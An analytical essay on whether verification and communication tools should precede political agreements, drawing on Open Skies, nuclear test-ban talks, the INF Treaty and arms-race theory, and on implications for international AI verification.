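# Building coordination tools before dangerous technologies: the historical record and what it implies for AI

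## What it means to build coordination tools first

Since 1945, governments and scientists have tried several times to set up ways of talking to rivals, trading information with them or checking on them before a dangerous technology did serious harm. Most of these efforts concerned nuclear weapons. Others dealt with Antarctica, outer space and genetic engineering, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents. People who negotiate or study such arrangements disagree about whether the tools or the political agreement should come first. Some take a tools-first view and think states should build the means of contact and checking before they agree on limits. Those who take a politics-first view think states must first agree on restraint, and that tools built earlier achieve little or do harm.

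A coordination tool is a standing means for rivals to communicate, exchange data or check each other's conduct, such as a permanent line with operators at both ends. The term excludes one-off measures such as sending an envoy in an emergency. A dangerous capability is a technology that could cause very large harm through use, misuse or accident. Sequencing means deliberately choosing whether the tool, the capability or the agreed limit comes first.

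Coordination tools come in three kinds. A communication link carries messages between governments. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 as a dedicated link for crises. A data exchange is a regular declaration by each side of its forces, materials or activities. Under several of their treaties, the two superpowers told each other the number, type and location of all the nuclear weapons the treaty limited (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). A verification system lets the parties, or an international body, check whether a state is keeping its commitments. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit declared nuclear plants to check that the recorded uranium and plutonium are still there.

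Monitoring means collecting information on what a state or firm is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether it is keeping to an agreement. Baker treats the two as a pair, which suits treaties already in force, but only monitoring can begin before there is an agreement. A seismometer can record tremors from a foreign test site without a treaty, but nobody can verify compliance with a rule that nobody has accepted. A government that builds a "verification system" before an agreement exists is therefore building a monitoring system and guessing which rule it will be used to check.

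National technical means are the methods a state uses to monitor another from outside, by itself and without permission. They include satellites, radar that tracks missile tests, and distant seismometers. On-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place inside the inspected state. It needs extensive permission, even though the work is often simple. Baker describes inspectors counting items, using tape measures and tipping cans of nuclear material to test their weight. A confidence-building measure is a step that makes conduct more predictable without limiting forces or technology. A hotline is one example, since both sides can install it and keep all their weapons.

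### Four dates, three orders and three tests

Arguments about sequencing often go wrong because people confuse when a tool was proposed with when it existed, or when a weapon was invented with when it spread. Four dates therefore matter for each case: when someone proposed the tool, when the tool first worked, when the capability was in use, and when the parties agreed on a limit. "In use" includes testing and deployment as well as use in combat.

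These dates give three possible orders. A tool can come before the capability exists or spreads, when the capability is in use but nobody has yet agreed to limit it, or after a near miss has frightened the parties into building the tool. A tool can fit more than one of these descriptions. The Washington-Moscow link followed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and preceded the first limits on the two sides' long-range missiles by nine years.

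Hotlines and nuclear test monitoring are the most common examples, but both came after the capability, so they are not evidence about preparing for a technology that has not yet arrived. Both superpowers had nuclear arsenals when they opened their hotline. Scientists from the two blocs did not meet to design a network for detecting tests until 1958, thirteen years after the first nuclear explosion. Baker places all three families of nuclear treaty, with their verification systems, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is a partial exception. For states without the bomb, its inspections preceded the capability, but they arrived at the same time as the treaty's limit on weapons.

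Success should also be divided into whether the parties built the tool, whether they used it, and whether it changed what states did. Each is harder to find evidence for than the one before. A working line or a treaty in force shows that the tool was built, and logs or flight counts show that it was used. Showing that it changed a government's conduct means comparing what the government did with what it would otherwise have done, and the evidence for that has to come from archives and memoirs, if there is any. Not every change is welcome, either. Miller writes in *Nuclear Hotlines* that a hotline's impact depends on whether leaders use it to calm a crisis or to put pressure on the other side.

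### Open Skies

Open Skies, a scheme for rivals to photograph each other's territory from the air, shows why the dates and the tests need to be kept separate. The American president, Eisenhower, proposed it at a four-power summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955) called for the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments and then let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose. Governments would study inspection, test it step by step, and "when that system is proved, then" reduce armaments, but only as far as the system could give assured results. He also conceded that no one had found a method of inspection that would make certain that nuclear weapons were eliminated. This is close to a pure version of the tools-first view, because the quality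 of the tool determines how far arms can be limited.

The Soviets responded the same evening. The American diplomat Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded the reaction of the Soviet party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev argued that overflights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had. He said they would leave armaments at their current level or even let them grow, and that the right way to lower tension was to reduce armaments. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that he would have given many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime.

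That exchange shows the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that reveals cheating also reveals secrets an opponent can exploit. A government can use a photograph of an airfield to confirm that no attack is under way, and its air force can use the same photograph to choose targets. U.S. Senator William Knowland felt the same unease about Soviet flights. He pictured hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs on the United States during their "peaceful" reconnaissance, according to the minutes in the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955).

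Both leaders favoured some inspection, but each wanted the kind that would show him what he most feared. In the same minutes, Eisenhower recalled that Khrushchev had asked him to accept a Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which covered ports and airports and was meant to reveal any forward movement of forces. Eisenhower offered to accept it if the Soviets would accept his. Khrushchev did not reply. They also disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Khrushchev objected that the American plan had nothing to do with reducing arms, and Eisenhower answered that it would ease tensions and that reductions would then follow. Some onlookers sided with Khrushchev on this point. New Delhi's *Hindustan Standard*, in TIME's press round-up *Ike's Proposal*, argued that swapping photographs would do nothing practical for peace until states had agreed on the main issues of disarmament.

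In December 1955 the United Nations General Assembly voted 56 to 7, over Soviet opposition, to give priority to measures of this kind. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, declined again in February 1956.

By then Eisenhower had another way to get the photographs. The U-2, a spy plane that could fly at about 72,000 feet, was well along in development when he spoke at Geneva, and he had said privately that he would try the proposal once and fly the U-2 if Moscow refused. The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. One of its tasks was to count the new Bison bombers. Observers had reported more than thirty of them at a 1955 air show, where the same ten aircraft had circled back and flown past several times. An exchange of blueprints would have cleared up this sort of error, but the error also suggests why Moscow might refuse one, since it made the Soviet air force look bigger than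 it was.

A Soviet rocket unit shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and Khrushchev (1960), in *Summit Conference Statement*, denounced the flight as espionage. Satellites took over almost at once. The Eisenhower Library's *U-2 Spy Plane Incident* includes a White House memorandum of 26 August that year on how to handle satellite reconnaissance products. The superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and, as Baker notes of the early treaties, relied on national technical means alone to check compliance. Overhead photography, which Khrushchev had dismissed in 1955 as intelligence gathering, had become the accepted way of checking an agreement.

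| | Flights by consent (Open Skies) | Photography without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the tool | July 1955 | 1954 (U-2) |
| Tool first working | January 2002 | July 1956 (U-2), 1960 (satellites) |
| Nuclear weapons in use | 1945 (United States), 1949 (Soviet Union) | 1945, 1949 |
| Limit on long-range missiles | 1972 | 1972 |

Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in 1955, well before the 1972 limit, but it did not work until thirty years after that limit. The monitoring that was in place before 1972 needed nobody's agreement. This history partly supports both views. The tools-first side can fairly point out that monitoring existed for more than a decade before there was anything to verify, and that the 1972 agreements depended on it. But the consent Eisenhower asked for was itself a political agreement, and it was not politically possible in 1955. Secret photographs were also a poorer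 substitute in one respect, because Eisenhower wanted both sides to feel safe from surprise attack, and such photographs reassure only the government that holds them.

The consent came as the Cold War was ending. President George H. W. Bush revived the idea on 12 May 1989, NATO and the Warsaw Pact began talks in February 1990, and governments signed the Treaty on Open Skies on 24 March 1992, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Treaty on Open Skies*. In the preamble, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the parties welcomed events that had "transformed the security situation from Vancouver to Vladivostok" and noted that the flights could help to monitor "existing or future" arms control agreements. The text thus preserved Eisenhower's hope that inspection would lead to limits, but the politics had to change before governments agreed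 to the treaty, and even then it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002.

Its rules addressed the trade-off in some detail. Each party had to accept a yearly quota of flights and could fly no more than it accepted. The United States had a quota of 42, Russia and Belarus shared a quota of 42, and every other party had 12 or fewer. An observing state gave 72 hours' notice and could then ask to fly over any point in the country. Camera resolution was limited to 30 centimetres, and every sensor had to be commercially available to all parties, so that no one gained from better equipment. The observed state received a copy of the data, and other members could buy copies.

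Parties to the Treaty on Open Skies had flown more than 1,500 missions by 2020, according to Davis, in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Whether the flights changed what states did is much harder to show. *Turbulence in arms control* (Lavikainen, 2020) reports that members made 22 flights over Russian territory during the first phase of the war in Ukraine, but the war continued. Members could share the images openly, which governments usually cannot do with satellite pictures because they want to hide what their satellites can see. In December 2018, at Ukraine's request, the United States flew a special mission over that country and announced that the purpose was to demonstrate its commitment to Ukraine's defence. This may have been valuable, but it was more a signal to a rival than reassurance. Russia used the treaty for its own ends by designating a refuelling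 airfield in annexed Crimea, where a Western crew's landing could have been taken as recognition of the annexation. Lavikainen concludes that the treaty could not mitigate the conflict between the great powers. That seems right for the years after 2014. In the quieter years before, successful reassurance would have left few traces, so the lack of a documented success is weak evidence of failure.

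The treaty then lost its two main members. Russia had barred flights near its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia since 2010, and in 2014 it limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave on the Baltic, to 500 kilometres. The United States responded in 2017 with restrictions on flights over Hawaii. In 2018 a related dispute between Georgia and Russia blocked the distribution of quotas, and no regular flights took place. Davis notes that American compliance reports had included concerns about Russia for years but did not formally find it in violation until 2018, in the first report that the Trump administration drafted in full. In May 2020 Secretary of State Michael Pompeo gave notice of withdrawal on the grounds that Russian violations made membership "untenable", in the words of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. Ten NATO members and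 two partner states shared the concern about Russia but regretted the decision and said they would keep flying.

After the American exit took effect on 22 November 2020, Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but NATO countries could still photograph Russia, and Moscow suspected that they would pass the pictures to Washington. *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* (Graef) describes how Russia demanded legally binding assurances within days, how 16 European states rejected the ultimatum, and how the Biden administration told Moscow in May 2021 that it would not rejoin. Russia left on 18 December 2021, about two months before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Almost a third of all flights under the treaty had been over Russia and Belarus.

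The treaty remains in force among 32 states, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*, and most of them are NATO allies with little reason to inspect one another. Belarus is still a member. In BelTA's *MFA* (2025), a report from the Belarusian state news agency, a Belarusian diplomat said the two withdrawals had removed 80 per cent of the territory the treaty covered. Belarus has no observation aircraft of its own. It says that when it asked other members, particularly Germany and Romania, about leasing one, it was told that dialogue was impossible under the current military and political circumstances.

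## The case for building the tools first

In the spring of 1958, Eisenhower tried again to get the Soviet Union to work on inspection before the two governments had reached an agreement. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of nuclear tests and announced that it would hold no more if the United States and Britain also stopped. Khrushchev had written to Eisenhower of "the necessary international control". In his reply of 8 April, Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, asked what "necessary" meant, given that a state could carry out some kinds of test in secret. He proposed that both sides put their technicians to work at once, so that plans for control would be "in instant readiness" when a ban came. Khrushchev refused. By Eisenhower's account, he objected that technical studies were not worth starting until leaders had reached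 a final political agreement.

Eisenhower answered on 28 April with his second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (Eisenhower, 1958), in which he called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". He argued that if experts could agree on what each side would need to detect the other's violations of a test ban, both governments would be better placed to negotiate one. With the practical problems already solved, an agreement could also start operating very soon after ratification. He asked for very little in return, since the studies would let each side keep its own position on the timing of disarmament measures and how they depended on one another.

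Khrushchev gave way on 9 May, but agreed only to talks on detecting nuclear tests. Eisenhower welcomed this as partial acceptance in a third *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), and scientists from both sides met in Geneva that July. The two governments seem to have understood the purpose of the talks differently. According to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviets took "necessary preliminaries" to mean that the talks were a formality on the way to a certain treaty. The Americans thought the talks would establish whether a treaty was feasible. Leaving the purpose vague can make technical work easier to start, but it also postpones disagreement about what the work is for.

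Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining between enemies, applied similar reasoning to war. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) wrote that two nuclear powers trying to fight a restrained war might have only "a brief and busy instant" to judge whether the war was still limited. Twelve hours of confusion over how to make contact could ruin their chance of keeping it limited. He wanted governments to work out beforehand who would send and receive messages, on whose authority, over what equipment and through which intermediaries, and which people and facilities would take over if an attack destroyed the first ones. He thought each side should at least be able to hear an offer of surrender.

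Schelling expected adversaries to be reluctant to cooperate, but he thought one side could do part of the work alone. The United States would be more willing to answer a local attack with atomic weapons if it believed the fighting would stay limited, so the Soviets might refuse to discuss limits in order to keep the United States afraid of a wider war. To show how one side could act alone, Schelling imagined two people in an aeroplane, one of whom remarks that if he had to meet somebody down there, he would head for the highest hill in sight. The other thinks this is a stupid idea, but if the plane then fails and they parachute down separately, both know where to go. Similarly, a government could announce which channel it will listen to in a war, and its rival could use that channel without ever having replied to the announcement.

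In September 2026 two nuclear weapons specialists, Panda and James McKeon, urged people working on AI verification to "prepare technical work now, even if the political opportunity seems unlikely" (*Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda 2026). They accept that a lack of technology has sometimes held nuclear verification back, but they say the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad, and they expect the same for AI. This concession makes their advice more persuasive. On their account, preparing now is a bet that the politics will change for other reasons.

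### Protective technologies before dangerous ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related idea, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently block a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could influence which technologies came first, for example by advancing vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics ahead of biological weapons. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for guiding innovation. They distinguished technologies that make a risky technology safer, those that defend against it and those that replace it.

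Bostrom's idea supports distant seismometers better than hotlines or inspections, because seismometers, like vaccines, work without a rival's consent. Bostrom wanted protection to arrive before the dangerous capability, whereas Eisenhower wanted technical studies to come before the political agreement. By 1958 it was too late to develop protection before nuclear weapons, but studies could still come before an agreement.

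### Four arguments for starting early

The tools-first view rests on four separate arguments, and it is possible to accept some and reject others.

The simplest argument is that tools take years to build, while rivals may be willing to sign only for a short time. Eisenhower complained in his second letter that the practical problems would take time to solve and that "valuable time is now being wasted". Open Skies mildly supports him, since suitable aircraft and cameras had existed for decades when the politics changed in 1989, and governments only had to negotiate the rules. This argument does not depend on the rival's goodwill in the meantime. But a wrong guess about the future rule can waste the effort, because a tool designed to count missiles is little help in checking a ban on tests.

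A second argument is that known inspection methods make an agreement easier to accept. Suppose a government would gain G from mutual restraint, lose L if its rival cheated without being caught, and expose secrets worth S to inspectors. If it thinks the probability of undetected cheating is u, it should sign only if G is greater than uL + S. A government that does not know how well inspection works, or how intrusive it has to be, will probably assume the worst about both u and S. Technical work can replace those assumptions with estimates, and better methods can reduce the actual values.

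Much of the current enthusiasm for AI verification rests on this argument. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes "privacy-preserving" computation, which would reduce S. One party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program ran on the right data while seeing only the result. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that verification could give the two countries more room to cooperate on cross-border risks. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) predicts that AI arms control will fail without the means to check commitments. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, says that the United States and China must be able to trust each other before they can agree on red lines, and that verification technology would make this trust possible.

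Even if these stronger claims are right, they show only that an agreement needs verification. A government that expects to win a race may see no gain in restraint, in which case even perfect inspection will not persuade it to sign. Research can also hinder agreement by showing that cheating is easy to hide, although Eisenhower assumed that studies would help the two sides agree. In 1963, a common belief that seismologists could not reliably monitor underground explosions helped to prevent a complete test ban.

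The third argument is that scientists who have tested instruments together know how often those instruments go wrong, and can tell their own governments when a rival's data look genuine. Schelling made a similar point about mediators, arguing that even a little practice in using them might help to prepare "an instrument of the most extreme value". Panda and McKeon propose an exchange of verification experts. A photograph in their article shows American and Soviet flags flying on the same tower at the Nevada Test Site during one of the two countries' Joint Verification Experiments. The paper by Shih and colleagues is a small example of joint work, since the Chinese scholars Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong and the American scholar Jeffrey Ding all contributed to it.

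It is hard to tell how much this kind of trust achieves, because governments tend to allow such meetings when relations are already improving, and better relations could also account for any later agreement. Experts also cannot settle every question between themselves. Richards and Zavales observe that scientists can estimate how small an explosion a network would detect, but that whether this is good enough is ultimately a political question. In early 1958, an American panel judged the political merits of a test ban as well as the seismology, although none of its members were diplomats or political scientists. Opponents of a ban quickly attacked it for this.

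Finally, states can extend a weak first system. Baker recommends building an incomplete verification system for AI, with legal powers that would let governments close the gaps quickly once they have the political will. Officials would learn while the stakes were low whether they could tolerate the costs and the loss of secrecy, and later negotiators would have a precedent. Baker's main evidence is that all the strongest nuclear systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers, for instance, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles.

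That pattern is suggestive, but it is based on systems that became strong. To know how often weak systems become strong, one would also need to count those that stayed weak. A weak system can give false comfort in the meantime, as early nuclear safeguards did in Iraq, where inspections failed to stop a secret programme that came close to producing a weapon. Governments then strengthened the safeguards, but mainly because inspections had failed so badly.

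### A model of political openings

A simple model shows how much timing could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that political openings arrive at random, once a decade on average, and that each lasts two years. The tool takes six years to build.

A government that starts work when an opening appears will finish four years after it has closed. One that starts today will finish in six years, in time for the first opening if that opening begins at least four years from now. If openings arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every ten years, the chance that none begins in the next four years is e^(−4/10), or about 67 per cent, where e is about 2.718. More generally, if a tool takes T years to build, openings last d years and the average gap between them is m years, the chance of being ready for the first opening is e^(−(T − d)/m) whenever T is longer than d.

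In this model, each year of delay cuts a government's chance of being ready for the first opening by about a tenth, so a government that starts five years from now has a 41 per cent chance. Cutting the building time from six years to three raises the chance to 90 per cent for a government that starts today. If negotiators need the finished tool from the first day of the opening, the chance falls to 55 per cent.

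The benefit of starting early also depends on how much of the work a government can do alone. If the last two years of work require the rival's consent, the figure is still 67 per cent, because the opening is just long enough to complete them. If more than two years of work require consent, the tool is never ready in time, however early the rest began. Early work therefore makes most sense for tasks such as designing sensors or writing inspection software, and much less for a tool that consists mainly of equipment on the rival's territory.

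The comparison so far unfairly gives the government that waits no chance of success. That government could keep working after the first opening closes and be ready for a later one. A government that starts today has an 80 per cent chance that at least one opening it can use will begin within twenty years, compared with 48 per cent for a government that starts at the first opening and keeps working.

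This assumes that openings are equally likely in every year, that the tool works when finished and does not go out of date, and that it suits whatever rule the parties agree on. If the tool had only an even chance of suiting the rule, the 67 per cent would fall to about a third. The most important assumption is that building the tool neither causes nor prevents an opening. The table shows what happens if early work makes openings more or less frequent from today onward.

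| Effect of early work on openings | Average gap between openings | Chance of being ready for the first opening | Chance that a usable opening begins within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles their frequency | 5 years | 45% | 96% |
| None | 10 years | 67% | 80% |
| Halves their frequency | 20 years | 82% | 55% |

The chance of being ready for the first opening rises as openings become rarer, because a rarer opening tends to come later and so leaves more time to build. The 67 per cent is not the chance of an agreement, since a tool that put rivals off negotiating altogether would score very well on that measure. The twenty-year figures are a better guide. By those figures, starting today is better than waiting for the first opening and then persisting, unless the early work itself lengthens the average gap between openings from ten years to about twenty-five.

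Eisenhower would have chosen the top row, since he thought technical studies would help bring about an agreement. The bottom row fits the Soviet position in the mid-1950s that inspections without a treaty would help American spies and undermine Soviet security.

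## The case for settling the politics first

According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Khrushchev also called the technical talks that Eisenhower proposed in 1958 a deliberate attempt to delay the end of nuclear testing, and said that experts could not solve political problems anyway. A disagreement among the experts in late 1959 gave that last claim some support. American and Soviet seismologists studied records of the same underground explosions and estimated how many earthquakes a year would produce a stronger signal than a one-kiloton test. The Americans said about 25,000 and the Soviets ended at 3,000. A higher figure made a test ban look harder to police, and each delegation reached the figure that suited its government. Barth attributes the gap to science that was uncertain enough to allow both readings.

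The Soviet ambassador at the test ban talks, Semyon Tsarapkin, compared the American approach to hunters arguing over how to store a bearskin, and eventually over brands of mothballs, while the bear was still in the woods. *The politics of verification*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), presents this comparison alongside the Soviet argument about espionage. Moscow had objected to inspection without disarmament ever since Gromyko proposed in 1946 to ban the bomb first and work out controls afterwards. In 1961 the deputy foreign minister, Valerian Zorin, said that his government favoured the strictest control over disarmament but was "resolutely opposed to the establishment of control over armaments". The distinction makes military sense, because inspectors who count a country's remaining missiles learn what to target, which they would not learn from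 watching a missile being destroyed.

The Americans replied that sensible hunters check that they can preserve the skin before they shoot the bear, and that an agreement in principle may be worth no more than an agreement to invent an anti-gravity machine. The Soviet Union did not always insist on settling the politics first. Richards and Zavales record that in 1957 it offered to accept control posts on its territory before anyone signed a test ban.

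### Four separate claims

People who want to settle the politics first usually make some combination of four claims: that tools cannot create a shared interest in restraint, that governments can keep raising technical demands indefinitely, that a working tool can give false assurance, and that access exposes secrets. The evidence for these claims varies considerably.

Alva Myrdal, who ran Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, made a careful case for the claim about shared interest. In *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) criticised schemes "placed in a political vacuum" and argued that each disarmament measure depends on particular political changes more than people admit. SIPRI likewise judged that political shifts were far more likely to change attitudes to verification than the reverse. Solly Zuckerman, a former British chief scientific adviser, gave the 1987 INF Treaty as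 an example in The New York Review of Books. The treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Once Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on that goal, officials drafted the treaty, including detailed inspection rules, in barely a year. Within a year of its entry into force, the two sides had destroyed 1,269 missiles. Zuckerman thought that officials left to discuss verification by themselves could have prolonged the talks endlessly.

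The strategist Colin Gray went further in *House of Cards* (1992). According to the book's catalogue description on LibraryCat, his "Arms Control Paradox" is that the more motivated states are to fight one another, the less interest they have in arms control, so it is available only when they need it least. Gray still has followers. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) reuses Gray's subtitle and calls it "culturally egotistical" for Americans to assume that opponents share their goals. The foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) praises the book for showing a century of agreements that put the United States at a disadvantage.

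Gray's paradox seems too strong, because it treats hostility as a single quantity. Two governments can want to defeat each other and still dread nuclear war, and the superpowers signed their 1972 limits while the United States was fighting a Soviet ally in Vietnam. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes from a broader set of cases that arms control is possible both when relations are tense and when they are better. But this supports arms control more than it supports the tools-first view. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, fear of catastrophe drove the Cold War negotiators, and that fear will become harder to generate the longer nuclear weapons go unused. Verification tools such as seismometers do not create that fear. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, concedes the same point about AI while arguing for careful verification design.

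### Verification as an excuse

In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), Myrdal also held both superpowers responsible for the danger of nuclear war and accused the United States of sabotaging several major openings for disarmament, according to Kirkus Reviews. Zuckerman summed up her complaint as one of "subterfuges and half-truths". She had already told audiences in 1967 that monitoring raised "no unsurmountable technical or financial problems". If she was right, governments that kept asking for better verification were making excuses.

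There is good evidence that some demands for inspection were meant to prevent agreement. Gerard Smith, who led the American team in the first talks on long-range missiles, wrote that President Nixon told him to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed to ban missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow was unlikely to accept. Herbert York, President Carter's chief negotiator on a test ban, found that officials in the American and British delegations were "determined to stop any progress", whatever their leaders wanted.

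The spring of 1955 is a less familiar case. In March the Western powers told a United Nations subcommittee that no stage of disarmament should begin until an international control body reported that it could enforce that stage. The Soviet inspection plan of 10 May, which Khrushchev later asked Eisenhower to accept, moved towards the Western position by allowing control posts during the first stage. The American delegate welcomed the change and said a week later that the gap had narrowed. But his government broke off the talks, later withdrew all its earlier positions on levels of disarmament, and proposed Open Skies instead. SIPRI reads this as a lost opportunity. However, the American delegate also said that the Soviet inspections fell short of minimum safety requirements, and it is hard to tell from the public record how much that objection mattered.

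Even sincere governments can keep asking for better detection, because no measurement determines how much is enough. One proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives counted a monitoring system as adequate even if it missed secret production of up to one per cent of the American stockpile each year, which was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, expected that a president who called this adequate would end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

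The objection that early technical work helps governments delay is weaker than it looks, because a government that wants to stall can do so without raising verification. Soviet negotiators in the 1950s could stall by calling for "general and complete disarmament", which nobody expected to happen. Technical work can also make stalling more embarrassing. When the Reagan administration said that nobody could verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons, outside analysts made a strong case that such a ban was highly verifiable, which is partly why people suspected the administration of not wanting one.

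### False assurance

A tool that works may make people feel safer than they are, or make a continuing arms race look acceptable. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) notes that scholars and commentators often cite the mere existence of negotiations as evidence that states are becoming more cooperative. Tools may also replace limits. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many former champions of binding treaties turned in the 1990s to joint projects and voluntary transparency as a faster way to reduce nuclear threats. This may have been sensible while relations were good, but it meant that fewer people were pressing for legal limits that might have outlasted those good relations.

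The evidence here is thin, since nobody can observe the treaties that governments would otherwise have sought. There is also evidence against the concern about complacency. According to an essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, consistent American verification and the ability to respond in time helped keep Russia from gaining a clear military advantage through its treaty violations. Detection protects a state if its government acts on what it learns, and a government may well ignore a warning if responding would end a popular agreement.

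### The trade-off between transparency and security

The best-supported claim is that access exposes secrets. In 1955 the United States had the weapons to attack Soviet nuclear forces but lacked an accurate list of targets, so Open Skies flights would have strengthened the weakest part of its war plans. On the American side, William Colby, a former CIA director, doubted that the aircraft maker Lockheed would enjoy seeing Soviet colonels "walking through their secret skunk works".

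Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a general theory on this problem. They start by asking why two states would arm when they could, in principle, agree on the settlement that an arms race would lead to and save the money. The usual answer is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state could remove that fear by opening its territory until it had nowhere left to cheat, so openness itself must have a drawback.

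In their model, one state may arm and another monitors it. In each round, the monitor either offers a settlement or takes costly action (war, sanctions or its own build-up). The other state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer, and then whether to arm in secret. Arming costs money and may fail in any given round. The monitor may miss secret arming but never gets a false alarm. Openness makes detection more likely, but may also help the monitor in a later war or arms race, because its inspectors have seen where things are and how well they work.

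Without an agreement, the second state stays closed and arms, and the monitor either accepts this or responds. Under an agreement, the monitor offers better terms in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. For the agreement to last, monitoring must be good enough that the second state does not benefit from cheating, which sets a minimum level of transparency. It must also reveal so little that the monitor would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned, which sets a maximum. If the monitor's own satellites and spies provide the minimum, the states can agree without inspectors. Otherwise, they need inspectors, and can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

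This complicates the tools-first argument that better methods can reduce both the risk of undetected cheating and the value of the secrets exposed. With ordinary inspections, reducing one tends to increase the other.

An example simpler than the paper's model shows each outcome. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 to each state. A state that cheats undetected keeps the 10 and gains 30 more, while one that is caught loses the 10. If p is the chance of detection, a state has no incentive to cheat when 30(1 − p) is no more than 10p, so p must be at least 75 per cent. The monitor's own intelligence provides 35 per cent, and inspectors must provide the rest. Suppose each extra ten percentage points of detection also gives the monitor secrets worth 2. The monitor will keep the agreement as long as those secrets are worth no more than 10 in total, which allows detection of up to 85 per cent. The table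 compares this case with two others.

| Illustrative case | Extra gain from undetected cheating | Value of secrets exposed per ten points | Minimum detection | Maximum detection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that are slow to build and easy to see | 5 | 5 | 33% | 55% | Agreement without inspectors, since 35% is enough |
| Hidden weapons, narrow inspections | 30 | 2 | 75% | 85% | Agreement with inspectors |
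| Hidden weapons, broad inspections | 30 | 5 | 75% | 55% | No agreement |

One surprising result is that states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if monitoring exposed no useful secrets. With perfect monitoring, a state would see any cheating by the other side at once and could respond exactly as it would have without an agreement, so it would risk nothing by signing.

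### The evidence from three arms races

The battleship treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit the top row. Battleships were huge, took years to build and stood in open shipyards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of a new one "from one source or another". The great powers limited them without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, because a civilian aircraft factory could quickly turn to bombers and a country with conscription could quickly expand its army. Inspectors could have checked such limits, as they had in Germany after the First World War. But Britain feared that inspectors would reveal how little war material it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". It was worried partly because France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

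Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War fits the bottom row. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but proving this would have meant letting inspectors into Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the programmes and protected him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off, but the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout, and if it would have wanted him gone even after full disclosure, the main obstacle was political.

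In the first round of the INF negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", until its officials realised they could not accept such inspections at home. In the second round, it proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, concluded that their generals objected to inspections mainly because they wanted to hide waste and incompetence.

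Both sides of the sequencing debate can use this case. The sensor was a technical improvement that exposed fewer secrets, while the Soviet change of mind was a political judgement by new leaders, much as Zuckerman described it. The case also exposes a weakness in the theory, which relies on how severe officials thought the trade-off was. Officials who want an agreement will probably judge the risks of inspection to be milder than those who do not. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure shows that the trade-off arose in some very large races, but not how much of the spending it caused.

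Politics-first writers also shouldn't rely on the theory for everything. It assumes that both states would gain from restraint, because arming costs money, so it doesn't support the claim that they lack a shared interest. It also treats monitoring as the main obstacle, and engineers can sometimes improve monitoring.

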